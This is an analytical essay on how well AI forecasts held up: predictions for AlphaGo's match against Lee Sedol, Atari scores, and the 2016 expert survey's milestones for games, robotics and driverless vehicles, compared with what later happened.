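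Astral Codex Ten treats the forecasters' 30 percent as evidence that the win surprised them along with everyone else. They were surprised, but they had been much less pessimistic than Coulom. At a constant 30 percent chance per year, a win becomes as likely as not within about two years. A crowd that expected a ten-year wait would have given about 7 percent for the first year.

The best-known record of forecasts for the match against Lee is on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the organisation that grew out of Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Its question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 1,224 forecasts from 571 people and ended at 98 percent for AlphaGo. That final figure is useless as a forecast of the match because the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games. Figures quoted in a later online argument put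 AlphaGo's chances at 65 percent on Good Judgment Open on 8 March, the day before the first game, and at 64 percent on Metaculus, with both fairly steady since early February.

The argument had started because someone remembered superforecasters, people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments, giving AlphaGo only about a 20 percent chance. The crowd figures don't show whether that is right, since anyone could join either site. Some superforecasters were very sceptical. One on Good Judgment Open went from 10 percent down to 5, and another gave 8 percent. But a questioner on the site pointed out to both of them that other participants were above 60 percent, and two people's forecasts don't show what the average superforecaster thought.

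The superforecaster who gave 5 percent had thought about it carefully. He wrote that Fan would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet had taken two informal games from AlphaGo. He also made Schaeffer's comparison with chess, which made five months look very short. The questioner replied that DeepMind had picked the date and put up a $1 million prize, and asked why it would do that in March rather than a few months later if it had only a 5 percent chance of winning. The superforecaster preferred not to read too much into DeepMind's behaviour, which in hindsight was his main mistake.

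The forecaster who gave 8 percent was less committed to that figure than he appeared. He agreed that it meant he should gladly risk $3 on Lee to win $2, but he wouldn't place the bet. He also admitted that part of the figure was "playing the game" on the site, which suggests that a forecast made with no money at stake may be as much a tactic as a belief.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. For AlphaGo's win, a forecast of 65 percent scores 0.12, 50 percent scores 0.25, and 5 percent scores 0.90. The crowd correctly favored AlphaGo, but one match is very little evidence, since even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events given a 5 percent chance happen one time in 20.

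Go players did worse. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), a forum poll opened in late January, drew 113 votes, of which 80 were for Lee, 23 were for AlphaGo and ten were for too close to call. The most popular answer was a 4–1 win for Lee, but AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, though he told reporters that he was less sure about a match a year later (Associated Press, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, 2016).

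The players knew more about Go than the general crowd did, and may have relied too much on the October games. One started with a published rating that gave Fan a 3 percent chance of beating Lee in a single game, raised that chance to 5 percent for AlphaGo, and calculated a 77 percent chance that Lee would win all five. Another pointed out that the 5–0 result against Fan was informative, because a program needs to win about 87 percent of its games to have even odds of winning five in a row. A third argued that AlphaGo would improve before March and Lee would not.

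The crowd then overcorrected in AlphaGo's favor. After AlphaGo won the first two games, 73 people on Metaculus answered the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and put the chance at 25 percent, or about 9 percent per game. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March.

### Atari scores

Brundage made a more precise kind of forecast in 2016, about video games. Researchers were testing learning programs on several dozen Atari games and reporting each score as a percentage of a human tester's. A median of 200 percent means the program at least doubled the human's score on half of the games. Forecasters can track this median as it rises with nearly every new paper, whereas a Go match gives them only a win or a loss.

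In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best published results and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through them. In May he wrote that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median score would be around 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. DeepMind submitted two papers to a conference that autumn, with one score roughly at the bottom of his range and the other roughly at the top. Since he was forecasting the best score, only the higher one counts, and his forecast was about right.

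The forecast was a modest success, because Brundage had looked only seven months ahead, his range was wide enough to cover both of his trend lines, and he judged the result himself from a graph. He had given no probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated. He corrected this in his forecasts for 2017, giving an 80 percent probability to a median score between 300 and 500 percent and a 60 percent probability to one between 400 and 500 percent.

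The short horizon probably helped most. Seven months left little time for a new company to greatly increase the effort going into Atari, which is the kind of change that made the Go trend lines drawn after 2012 inaccurate. DeepMind was already working on Atari, and the graph included its earlier results.

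## How the 2016 survey asked about milestones, including its Go question

The people who made the forecasts of Go and chess chose what to predict and how to word it. Grace and colleagues instead asked hundreds of machine learning researchers about 32 milestones in fixed wording and published all the results, so nobody could select the most striking answers afterwards. Their survey is therefore the best single test of whether experts expect narrow milestones too early or too late. But the answers depend heavily on how Grace and colleagues asked the questions, and several journalists misunderstood the one about Go.

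### Who answered

Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. 352 of them (21 percent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation offered payment but did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to take part.

Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey at AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the expected completion time as about 12 minutes. That isn't long enough to think about 32 milestones, so each respondent got four at random. The Go question received 42 answers, and the number per milestone ranged from 24, for beating the best StarCraft II players, to 52, for working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

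Grace and colleagues also looked up 399 of the nonrespondents. These 399 had been in the field longer than the respondents, an average of 11.1 years compared with 8.6, and had more citations. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. They found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but did not report checking this for the narrow milestones.

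A bigger limitation is that the respondents were experts in machine learning generally, so someone who worked on image recognition could easily be asked about folding laundry and the Putnam competition. In a later version of the paper, Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader group almost the same question about machines outperforming people at everything. The median answers were close, at 2065 for Walsh's roboticists, 2061 for his AI experts and 2057 for the machine learning researchers. But Grace and colleagues acknowledged that the groups might still disagree about other things, and folding laundry is a likely example.

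### What "feasible" meant

The questionnaire counted a task as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a year", regardless of whether any lab would choose to.

Forecasts of feasibility should therefore be earlier than forecasts of a public demonstration, even for tasks that labs want to work on. If a lab could build a laundry-folding robot in 11 months, the task is feasible today, but the demonstration is at least 11 months away. Widespread use would normally come later still, because the robot would have to be cheap and reliable enough for shops to buy.

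A delay of most of a year makes little difference to the Putnam forecast of 33.8 years, but it could be nearly a third of the survey's shortest forecast, which was three years for playing the video game Angry Birds better than the best humans.

Nobody can observe feasibility directly. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible by that date, and probably some months earlier, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it was infeasible if no lab has tried. It is therefore safer to conclude that the respondents were too pessimistic than that they were too optimistic.

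All this assumes that respondents used the definition. They saw it once, in the fifth of seven parts of a short survey, and some may have pictured the first headline or product instead. Their forecasts would then be closer to predictions of arrival dates, and the allowance for feasibility would be too generous.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways, and each respondent saw only one of them. A fixed-probabilities question asked in how many years the task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. A fixed-years question asked for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the results that AI Impacts published are for 20.)

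The fixed-years question generally produced later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities question, although the two should agree. A researcher who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible in ten years should answer "50 percent" when asked how likely it is within ten years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that for sorting images of unfamiliar objects into new classes, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was an even chance after 4.5 years, while the median answer to the fixed-years question was 50 percent within ten years.

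In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) counted 28 of the 32 tasks as likely within ten years based on the fixed-probabilities answers, but only 16 based on the fixed-years answers. The median fixed-probabilities answer was exactly ten years for 15 of those 28 tasks, so if each of those medians had been 11 years, the count would have dropped to 13.

So many answers of exactly ten years suggest people were making quick guesses. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares them to answers in opinion polls in which a slight change of wording changes the result, because many people have no settled view and make one up when asked. A researcher who has never thought about machine-written pop songs may find "ten years" a reasonable answer to one question and "30 percent" to the other, without noticing that they conflict. Grace took the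 differences as a sign that the guesses were not very reliable, but still thought them better than nothing.

Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not established which form of question produced more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues therefore combined the answers to both forms. This is defensible, but it means that many of their published dates lie between two quite different sets of answers.

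### From three answers to a pooled median

To turn each respondent's three answers about a task into a probability curve, Grace and colleagues used a gamma curve, which starts at zero and rises towards 100 percent. Its formula is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ s^(k−1) e^(−s) ds, with s running from 0 to t/θ.

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent.

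Take a hypothetical respondent who gives the Go task a 10 percent chance in 3.5 years, 50 percent in 8.5 years and 90 percent in 19.5 years. (These are the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, treated here as one person's.) The fitting method, least squares, looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(3.5) − 0.10)² + (F(8.5) − 0.50)² + (F(19.5) − 0.90)².

The best values are close to k = 2.5 and θ = 4 years, which give the following curve.

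| Years from the survey | Respondent's probability | Probability on the curve | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10% | 11.7% | +1.7 |
| 8.5 | 50% | 48.6% | −1.4 |
| 19.5 | 90% | 91.7% | +1.7 |

The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it slightly misses all three points. For example, it reaches 50 percent after 8.7 years instead of 8.5, which hardly matters.

A second hypothetical respondent gets the fixed-years question and gives a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 25 percent within 20 and 60 percent within 50. These are again the median answers for Go. The best-fitting curve has k at about 1.5 and θ at about 34 years, and it reaches 50 percent after roughly 40 years.

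The last step is to average the two probabilities at each point in time. After ten years the first curve is at 58 percent and the second at 10 percent, so the average is 34 percent. After a little over 15 years the curves are at about 82 and 18 percent, so the average is 50 percent. The pooled median for these two people is therefore about 15 years. Neither gave an answer near that, and the midpoint of their medians is about 24 years. Grace and colleagues did the same with 42 people's curves for Go and got a median of 17.6 years.

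The gamma curve and the averaging are both open to question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined them using answers from a 2023 repeat of the survey. Some of the curves fit poorly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Still, using curves that passed exactly through each respondent's three points hardly changed the pooled results. Using the median probability at each date instead of the mean changed them considerably, and Adamczewski was very unsure which was better. The 2016 results are probably also sensitive to this choice, since Grace and colleagues used the same method and their respondents also disagreed widely.

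The pooled medians also look more precise than they are, and the decimal in 17.6 means very little. The paper's chart shows a range of dates around each median, but that range represents how uncertain the respondents were, not how much the median might have changed if a different 42 people had answered.

### What the survey asked about Go

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol seven weeks before the survey opened, so asking when a program would beat a top player would have been pointless. Grace and colleagues instead asked about learning the game from as little practice as a person, which AlphaGo still couldn't do. This weakness was already well known. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) had reported that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games rather than thousands.

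The survey's Go task was to defeat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". By the survey's figures, Lee had played 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million, so a program would have to reach the same level with about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo. The limit is not especially harsh, since 50,000 games is more than four a day for 30 years.

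AlphaGo would have exceeded the limit even without playing against itself. Its first network was trained on 30 million positions from human games, equivalent to about 200,000 games, or four times the limit.

The wording leaves some doubt about what counts as a game. The figure of 50,000 leaves out what human professionals learn from teachers and from studying other people's games. The question also doesn't specify whether the imaginary games that a program plays out during a tree search count as training. These details could affect whether a later program has met the condition.

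The survey produced three main results for this task.

| Answers used | Forecast | When the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities question | 10% after 3.5 years, 50% after 8.5, 90% after 19.5 | End of 2024 |
| Fixed-years question | 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20, 60% within 50 | Between 2036 and 2066 |
| Both, pooled by Grace and colleagues | 50% after 17.6 years | Early 2034 |

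The two groups disagreed more about Go than about most other tasks. Of the 28 tasks that the fixed-probabilities group expected within ten years, the fixed-years group gave Go the lowest ten-year probability. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the groups contained different people and only about 20 in each would have seen the Go question.

Any later comparison depends heavily on which answers are used. Alexander lists the task correctly, including the limit on training, but uses the 8.5-year answer, which puts his forecast date in 2024. Under the pooled median, the same task wouldn't count as late until almost a decade after that.

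Most respondents seem to have noticed the limit. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question gave the task only a 10 percent chance of being feasible within 3.5 years. Anyone who had overlooked the limit would have thought of AlphaGo and answered that the task was already feasible, or very nearly.

### How the press reported it

The paper came out in May 2017, the same month AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, so its Go forecast was bound to attract attention. Grace's *Media* page cites a count of 137 news stories about the survey. Several cited the Go result as proof that the experts were unreliable.

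MIT Technology Review was among them. Robotics Law Journal published nearly the same article as *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017). According to the article, the experts had predicted that AI would be better than humans at Go "by about 2027", and DeepMind had needed "two years rather than 12". The 12 years came from dating the survey to 2015, the year of the two conferences. InsideHook made the same dating mistake and reported that the event forecast for 2027 had "already happened last week".

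VentureBeat's *Why 1634 experts were totally wrong about the future of AI* (2017) said that Google had beaten the forecast by "a full 10 years". It also counted everyone Grace and colleagues had contacted as a respondent, although nearly four in five had not answered.

Tung (2017) published a better account, *AI experts predict the future*, on the technology site ZDNet. Tung gave a similar date, about 2028, but explained that the question required the program and its opponents to have played the same number of games. AI Impacts noted this in *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, its list of the coverage.

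The year 2027 doesn't match any of the three results for Go. The journalists may have read it off the paper's chart, since gotcha!'s *Who Is Right About The Pace Of AI?* also read the chart as showing Go about 12 years after 2016. Anyone who treated the question as a forecast of AlphaGo's victory and used the pooled median from the paper's table instead of 2027 would have found the experts wrong by almost 18 years.

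AlphaGo's victory over a top player was already famous when Grace and colleagues ran their survey in May 2016, and the Go question mentioned the program, so respondents were not predicting that victory. AlphaGo had not yet played Ke, the top-ranked player, but the question did not ask when a program would beat him by any available means. It limited the program's training, and neither the earlier victory nor the 2017 win over Ke met that limit.

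The survey therefore contains no forecast of AlphaGo's victory. Its Go question is about a program that learns from far fewer games than AlphaGo did, so it belongs with the other 31 tasks.

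## Survey milestones in games and robotics: forecasts and outcomes

Eleven of the survey's 32 milestones involve games or robots. Eight are about games, including Angry Birds and a version of Go that limits practice games, and three are about physical tasks: folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and running a race. Eight of the eleven forecast dates have passed.

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) judged which of the survey's 32 items somebody had publicly met. Of the eleven discussed here, he judged that two had been met, poker and explaining game moves. The forecast dates for Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft II and the 20-minute Atari item had passed by then or were just passing, so his check is enough to call those four late, even if somebody has met them since.

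| Milestone | Pooled median (years) | Forecast date | Closest system | Arrival date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best players | 3 | Mid-2019 | Competition programs | None known | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | Early 2020 | Pluribus | July 2019 | Early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Several robots shown in 2024 and 2025 | None known | Late |
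| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 6 | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar | None known | Late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | Early 2023 | EfficientZero | None known | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose hardware | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Generalist AI's two-armed robot | None known | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | Spring 2025 | Agent57 | March 2020 | Early |
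| Explain a machine's game moves to a layman | 10.2 | September 2026 | Language models | By February 2023, according to Levermore | Early, on weak evidence |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 11.8 | Spring 2028 | Honor's Lightning | None known | Open, but already feasible |
| Play a random new game like a novice after 10 minutes | 12.4 | Late 2028 | SIMA 2 | None known | Open |
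| Beat the best Go players with human-scale training | 17.6 | Early 2034 | AlphaGo Zero | None known | Open |

Of the eight items whose dates have passed, three came early and five late. That is close to an even split. If each had an even chance of arriving before its date, three or fewer would come early about 36 percent of the time. But the count depends on two contestable verdicts, on Atari and on explaining moves. Without them only poker was early, and one or none out of eight would happen only about 3.5 percent of the time. (Both figures treat the items as independent. Milestones in the same field tend to run early or late together, so even the second is weaker evidence than it looks.)

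How the question was asked made a bigger difference. In the answers AI Impacts published, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question gave each of the eleven milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by mid-2026. The median answers to the fixed-years question add up to about 5.3 milestones by the same date. Public demonstrations had shown at most four to be feasible by then, counting the race, so the more cautious fixed-years answers were much closer for games and robots.

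### Poker and the two Atari items

The World Series of Poker is a yearly festival of tournaments in Las Vegas. A sensible reading of "well enough to win" is that the program has to play at least as well as the people who usually win the main event. The phrase can't mean that a program would probably win, because the main event draws thousands of players and even the strongest has only a small chance of winning in a given year. Chris Moneymaker, an accountant and amateur player, won it in 2003.

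Pluribus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in July 2019. The World Series of Poker main event also uses no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, then improved on it during play by searching a few moves ahead. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won almost five big blinds per 100 hands, a good profit against players of that class. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. An earlier program, Libratus, had beaten professionals in January 2017, but only one opponent at a time, and most tournament poker is played at full tables.

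Pluribus never played a tournament. Every hand in its test began with the same number of chips, whereas tournament players' stacks grow and shrink and a player who runs out is eliminated. But the respondents were forecasting feasibility, and adapting Pluribus to uneven stacks was a much smaller job than building it. The respondents were therefore nearly right, as the milestone arrived about seven months early, after 84 percent of the forecast wait.

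The longer Atari item requires a program to outperform professional game testers on every Atari game without any game-specific knowledge. Brundage's successful 2016 forecasts were about the median score, which a program can raise while failing completely at several games. The hardest games were those like Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no feedback.

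On 31 March 2020, DeepMind announced that Agent57 had become the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games that researchers used for testing. The milestone therefore arrived early, five years before the forecast date. The survey's wording suggests that "all Atari games" meant these test games. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the shorter Atari item that an earlier program had outperformed professional testers on "47% of games". That was a share of the test games, since nobody had tried the program on the whole catalogue, and respondents who worked in the field would have understood "all Atari games" in the same way. Levermore counted the item as unmet in 2023, which is correct if the phrase covers every game sold for the console, because there are hundreds of others.

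Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of practice on its hardest game, or about 40 years of play at normal speed. The shorter Atari item allows 20 minutes of practice, but it only requires the system to outperform human novices on half of the games.

EfficientZero, published in late 2021, came closer than any other well-known program before the forecast date. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan. After a little under two hours of play, its median score across 26 games was 109 percent of the human tester's. That score is higher than the item requires, but EfficientZero had more than five times the permitted practice. It made 100,000 decisions, while a program that decides once every four frames makes about 18,000 in 20 minutes. It might have beaten novices with fewer decisions, but researchers had settled on the two-hour limit as their common test, and few had reason to report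 results at 20 minutes.

### Explaining a machine's moves

The item on explanations requires a program to explain a machine's moves, in any computer game the machine plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore accepted this as met by February 2023, more than three and a half years before the forecast date.

His verdict is generous for that date. Language models of early 2023 could write a fluent paragraph about almost any move, but they often lost track of the position on a chessboard, and nobody had tested them across the full range of games that machines play well. The wording makes the task easier for them, though, because the explanation only has to feel complete to someone who doesn't know the game and doesn't have to give the real reason for the move. A program like AlphaGo chooses a move using millions of numbers in a network and the results of a search,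 and a short account in words may be convincing but have little to do with either.

By September 2026 language models were far better at reading a screen and following a game, so the item would probably still count as early even if Levermore's date was a couple of years too soon. This is the weakest of the three early verdicts because it lacks a proper test with lay readers.

### Angry Birds and StarCraft

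The respondents were more confident about Angry Birds than about almost any other task. In this game, a player catapults birds at block structures to try to destroy the pigs inside. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question gave the task a 90 percent chance of being feasible within six years, by mid-2022.

Researchers have run a yearly competition for Angry Birds programs since 2012, with the stated aim of beating the best human players on new levels. In 2023, four years after the forecast date, Wolter, Haase and Kirsch reported in *AI Birds* that programs had not come close even to average players. Their own program was dominating the competition at the time, so they had no obvious motive to understate programs' abilities.

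Neural networks had succeeded at Go and Atari, but they did worse than older methods at Angry Birds. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes a program that learned in much the same way as the early Atari programs and entered the 2018 competition. In the quarter-final, each program had 30 minutes to play eight levels it had never seen. The network solved three and came sixth, with fewer than half the winner's points, which was the best result by any neural network up to then. The winner was the 2017 version of a program called Eagle's Wing. It beat the program's 2018 version by about 80,000 points, which does not suggest rapid progress. According to *Angry AI Birds* (2022), the organisers wrote at the end of 2022 that no deep-learning program had yet reached a semi-final. Most entrants looked for a good shot with the current bird and did not plan for the next one.

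General-purpose models did not solve the problem either, at least at first. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that take both images and text on a set of levels. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41 percent of them, compared with 65 percent for non-expert humans. The models sometimes hit an exposed pig directly but rarely found the one block whose removal would bring down a whole tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the gap may have closed. Even if it has, the milestone is late and requires more than matching casual players.

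Nobody had met the StarCraft II milestone by mid-2022, the forecast date. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the game's top league in 2019, but it got its information from the game's software rather than from video of the screen.

### Unfamiliar games, and Go with less practice

The forecast dates for two of the game milestones have not yet passed. One requires a program to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, though it may train on other games first. The forecast probability reached 50 percent by late 2028, although the fixed-years group gave a median probability of only 25 percent within ten years.

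SIMA 2, which DeepMind built on its Gemini language model and presented in November 2025, is probably the closest to such a player. It can carry out instructions in three-dimensional games that it did not train on. However, following an instruction to collect wood is easier than playing a game to win, and a random selection would also include fast shooting games and complicated strategy games. An ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed the adventure game Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it needed extra software and took hundreds of hours. Its training data presumably also included a great deal of text about Pokémon, and the survey doesn't specify whether that counts as practice. With two years left and models improving quickly, this milestone could easily arrive earlier than forecast.

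The forecast date for the Go item is early 2034. AlphaGo had needed about 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero cut that ratio to about 98 in October 2017. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, one version won 100 games to none against the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Most of the gap remained on a logarithmic scale, but DeepMind had reduced the ratio by a factor of 20 in a year and a half.

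A forecaster who extended that line would have expected a program to need only 50,000 training games within about two more years. Later open-source programs such as KataGo needed far less computing power than AlphaGo Zero but still learned from millions of games. Because computers can generate practice games easily, Go programmers have mostly tried to reduce computing time and have had little reason to reduce the number of games, so this milestone may not be reached until someone deliberately works on it.

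### Folding laundry and building LEGO

Robots could fold clothes before the survey, but very slowly. The survey's milestone was folding them as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and respondents gave this an even chance of happening by early 2022. That year SpeedFolding, a system from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour starting from a crumpled heap, compared with only a few an hour for earlier systems. It still took at least a minute and a half per garment, while a shop employee folds a T-shirt in seconds.

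Since then, companies have often demonstrated robots folding laundry. In October 2024 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took mixed clothes out of a dryer and folded them on a table. In spring 2025 a Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins over a 24-hour run, at about 60 percent of human speed. In August 2025 the company Figure had a humanoid fold towels. The Dyna result is the most informative because it covers both speed and endurance, but napkins are flat, square and all alike, while a shop worker also has to fold sweaters and trousers of every size. None of these demonstrations satisfies the survey item, and all of them came years after the forecast date.

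The LEGO item is harder to judge, mainly because the robot must be able to assemble "any" set from its pieces and printed instructions. Its hardware must also not be specialised for the purpose. The best relevant result cited in the survey in 2016 was a robot joining single large bricks. In September 2025 Generalist AI showed a robot with two ordinary grippers copying a small stack of bricks after watching a person build it. This is a real advance, since the robot worked out the steps by looking. But the item also covers sets of a thousand pieces with hinges, axles and stickers, and the forecast date had passed at the end of 2024.

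Robots can assemble more complicated objects when the objects are known in advance. For instance, the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 included a power-tool assembly contest for robot hands, according to Xinhua's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026). A team can practise a known task like this for months. The survey's item is difficult because the robot could be given any set.

### Running against people

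The race item, forecast for spring 2028, requires a bipedal robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. It is the only one of the three robot items that may still come early, and the evidence for it changed completely within a year.

In April 2025 Beijing's E-Town district held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, nearly three times as long as the fastest humans. Only six teams finished, and operators had to guide most of the robots along the course, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). That spring, it was reasonable to expect the survey milestone to arrive later than forecast.

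A year later, on 19 April 2026, the winning robot, Lightning, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record was 57:20, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before. Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, found its own way around the course. Two more of Honor's self-navigating robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). A remote-controlled robot ran a faster 48:19, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which put it behind all three.

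Lightning averaged about 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre over the 21 km of a half-marathon. At that pace it would finish 5 km in 11:57, more than 50 seconds faster than Berihu Aregawi's 2021 road record of 12:49. The half-marathon result is more impressive than a 5 km run at the same pace because Lightning kept it up for four times the distance.

At the August 2026 games, Lightning also beat the human record for 1,500 metres, running 2:30.22 against 3:26, according to *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026). Xinhua reports that another team's robot won a 1,500-metre final the same day in 2:21.64. Since robots have beaten the human records at distances well below and well above 5 km, they are very unlikely to be slower than people at distances in between.

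The race conditions are a more serious objection. The organisers chose and prepared the course, the robots did not have to avoid traffic, and support staff followed in vehicles. The rules allowed people to intervene with the self-navigating robots in four kinds of situation. Teams also swapped batteries, in under ten seconds at best, but this should matter less over 5 km, because one team needed only a single swap for the whole 21 km. The lack of traffic doesn't disqualify the result, because human road races also take place on closed, measured streets. The route also had turns of nearly 90 degrees, slopes of up to 8 percent and 100 metres of climbing in total.

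Even so, one robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier. But a lab that can enter several robots can still win if a few of them fall, because only one has to finish first.

No robot has yet run a 5 km street race against the fastest human runners, so the milestone is still open under the rule used here. However, the respondents were forecasting when the task would become feasible, and little seems likely to stop Honor from winning such a race within a year. Judged by feasibility, the milestone took at most 9.8 years instead of the forecast 11.8, so the respondents were somewhat too cautious. The next E-Town half-marathon is on 18 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026). Adding a 5 km race with elite runners to that event could resolve the question a year before the forecast date.

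### Driverless trucks and cars

Besides the 32 milestones, Grace and colleagues asked about whole occupations. An occupation counts as automatable when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone would use them. For truck drivers the pooled forecast gave an even chance by 2027. This is one of the few forecasts on which the two forms of question agreed, since both had a median of an even chance after ten years. (A table of regional results in the paper lists truck drivers at 41 years for North Americans. Its row labels seem to be mixed up, because the figure of 10.6 years listed for retail salespeople fits the headline forecast for truck drivers.)

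Driverless trucks do only part of a truck driver's job. At the end of April 2025, Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software kept doing the driving. Kodiak has supplied driverless trucks that haul sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields. Both companies chose routes that suited the technology. Human drivers also handle mountain roads in winter, reverse into cramped loading bays, check the load and deal with burst tires.

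The forecast date for truck driving, 2027, hasn't passed. The forecast requires only that some well-funded lab be able to automate the job by then, not that self-driving trucks be in wide use. Automating a few highway routes is still far short of automating the whole occupation, so the milestone will probably be late. The respondents allowed for a delay by giving a median estimate of 20 years, or 2036, for the 90 percent point in the fixed-probabilities question.

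Companies made bolder forecasts about cars. In August 2016, two months after the survey closed, Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial service in large numbers by 2021. Ford had no such car in service in 2021, and in October 2022 it shut down Argo AI, the company it had been funding to develop the system. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla had not made the drive by that date.

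Whether experts in general were too optimistic about driverless cars depends on what they were predicting. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Someone who predicted in 2016 that passengers would be able to hail a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 was right, but predictions of large numbers of driverless cars, or of cars that could go anywhere a person can drive, were years too early. Forecasts from companies that are selling cars or raising money are a poor guide to what their engineers believe.

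### Why some of these milestones ran late

A simple explanation for the game milestones that ran later than forecast is that hardly any well-funded groups were trying to reach them. A lab gets most of the publicity from the first superhuman result, so it has little reason to repeat it under harder conditions. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match against Ke Jie and did not go on to make AlphaStar play from video. The Angry Birds competition has mostly attracted university teams and students.

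If low effort explains the delays, the late milestones are weak evidence of how well the respondents judged what was feasible. An effort like DeepMind's on Go might have beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2019. But the game has also turned out to be harder than it looks. A tiny change in the angle of a shot can decide whether a tower falls, so the result is harder to predict than that of a move in Go, which a program can calculate exactly. Both neural networks and hand-written programs have struggled with this. Low effort probably explains much of the delay, but nobody can tell how much until a large lab works on the game.

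Companies spent a lot of money trying to build a laundry-folding machine, so lack of effort does not explain the missed milestone. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers developed a wardrobe-sized machine for folding clothes at home and went bankrupt in April 2019. FoldiMate, which was working on a similar product, closed in 2021. Investors have put far more into driverless vehicles. When well-funded teams try for years and miss the forecast date, the most likely explanation is that the forecast was too optimistic.

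Training data is scarce for physical tasks. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but there is no similar collection of data on the movements and forces involved in folding a shirt, so robotics companies have to create it. They often do this by having people steer robots through the task thousands of times, and each run takes about as long as the task itself.

Simulation can replace some of that data, which may be why running progressed so much faster than folding. A robot's body consists of rigid parts and motors whose behavior a computer can calculate quickly, so a program can practise running in simulation before the robot takes a step. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports that engineers at X-Humanoid designed a human-style arm swing for their robot, but after repeated practice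 in simulation it sprinted with its hands near its face. This put less load on its shoulder joints and kept them from overheating, and the robot won its 400-metre final running that way. Cloth is much harder to simulate because it bends in countless ways and its next shape depends on small details of friction and grip.

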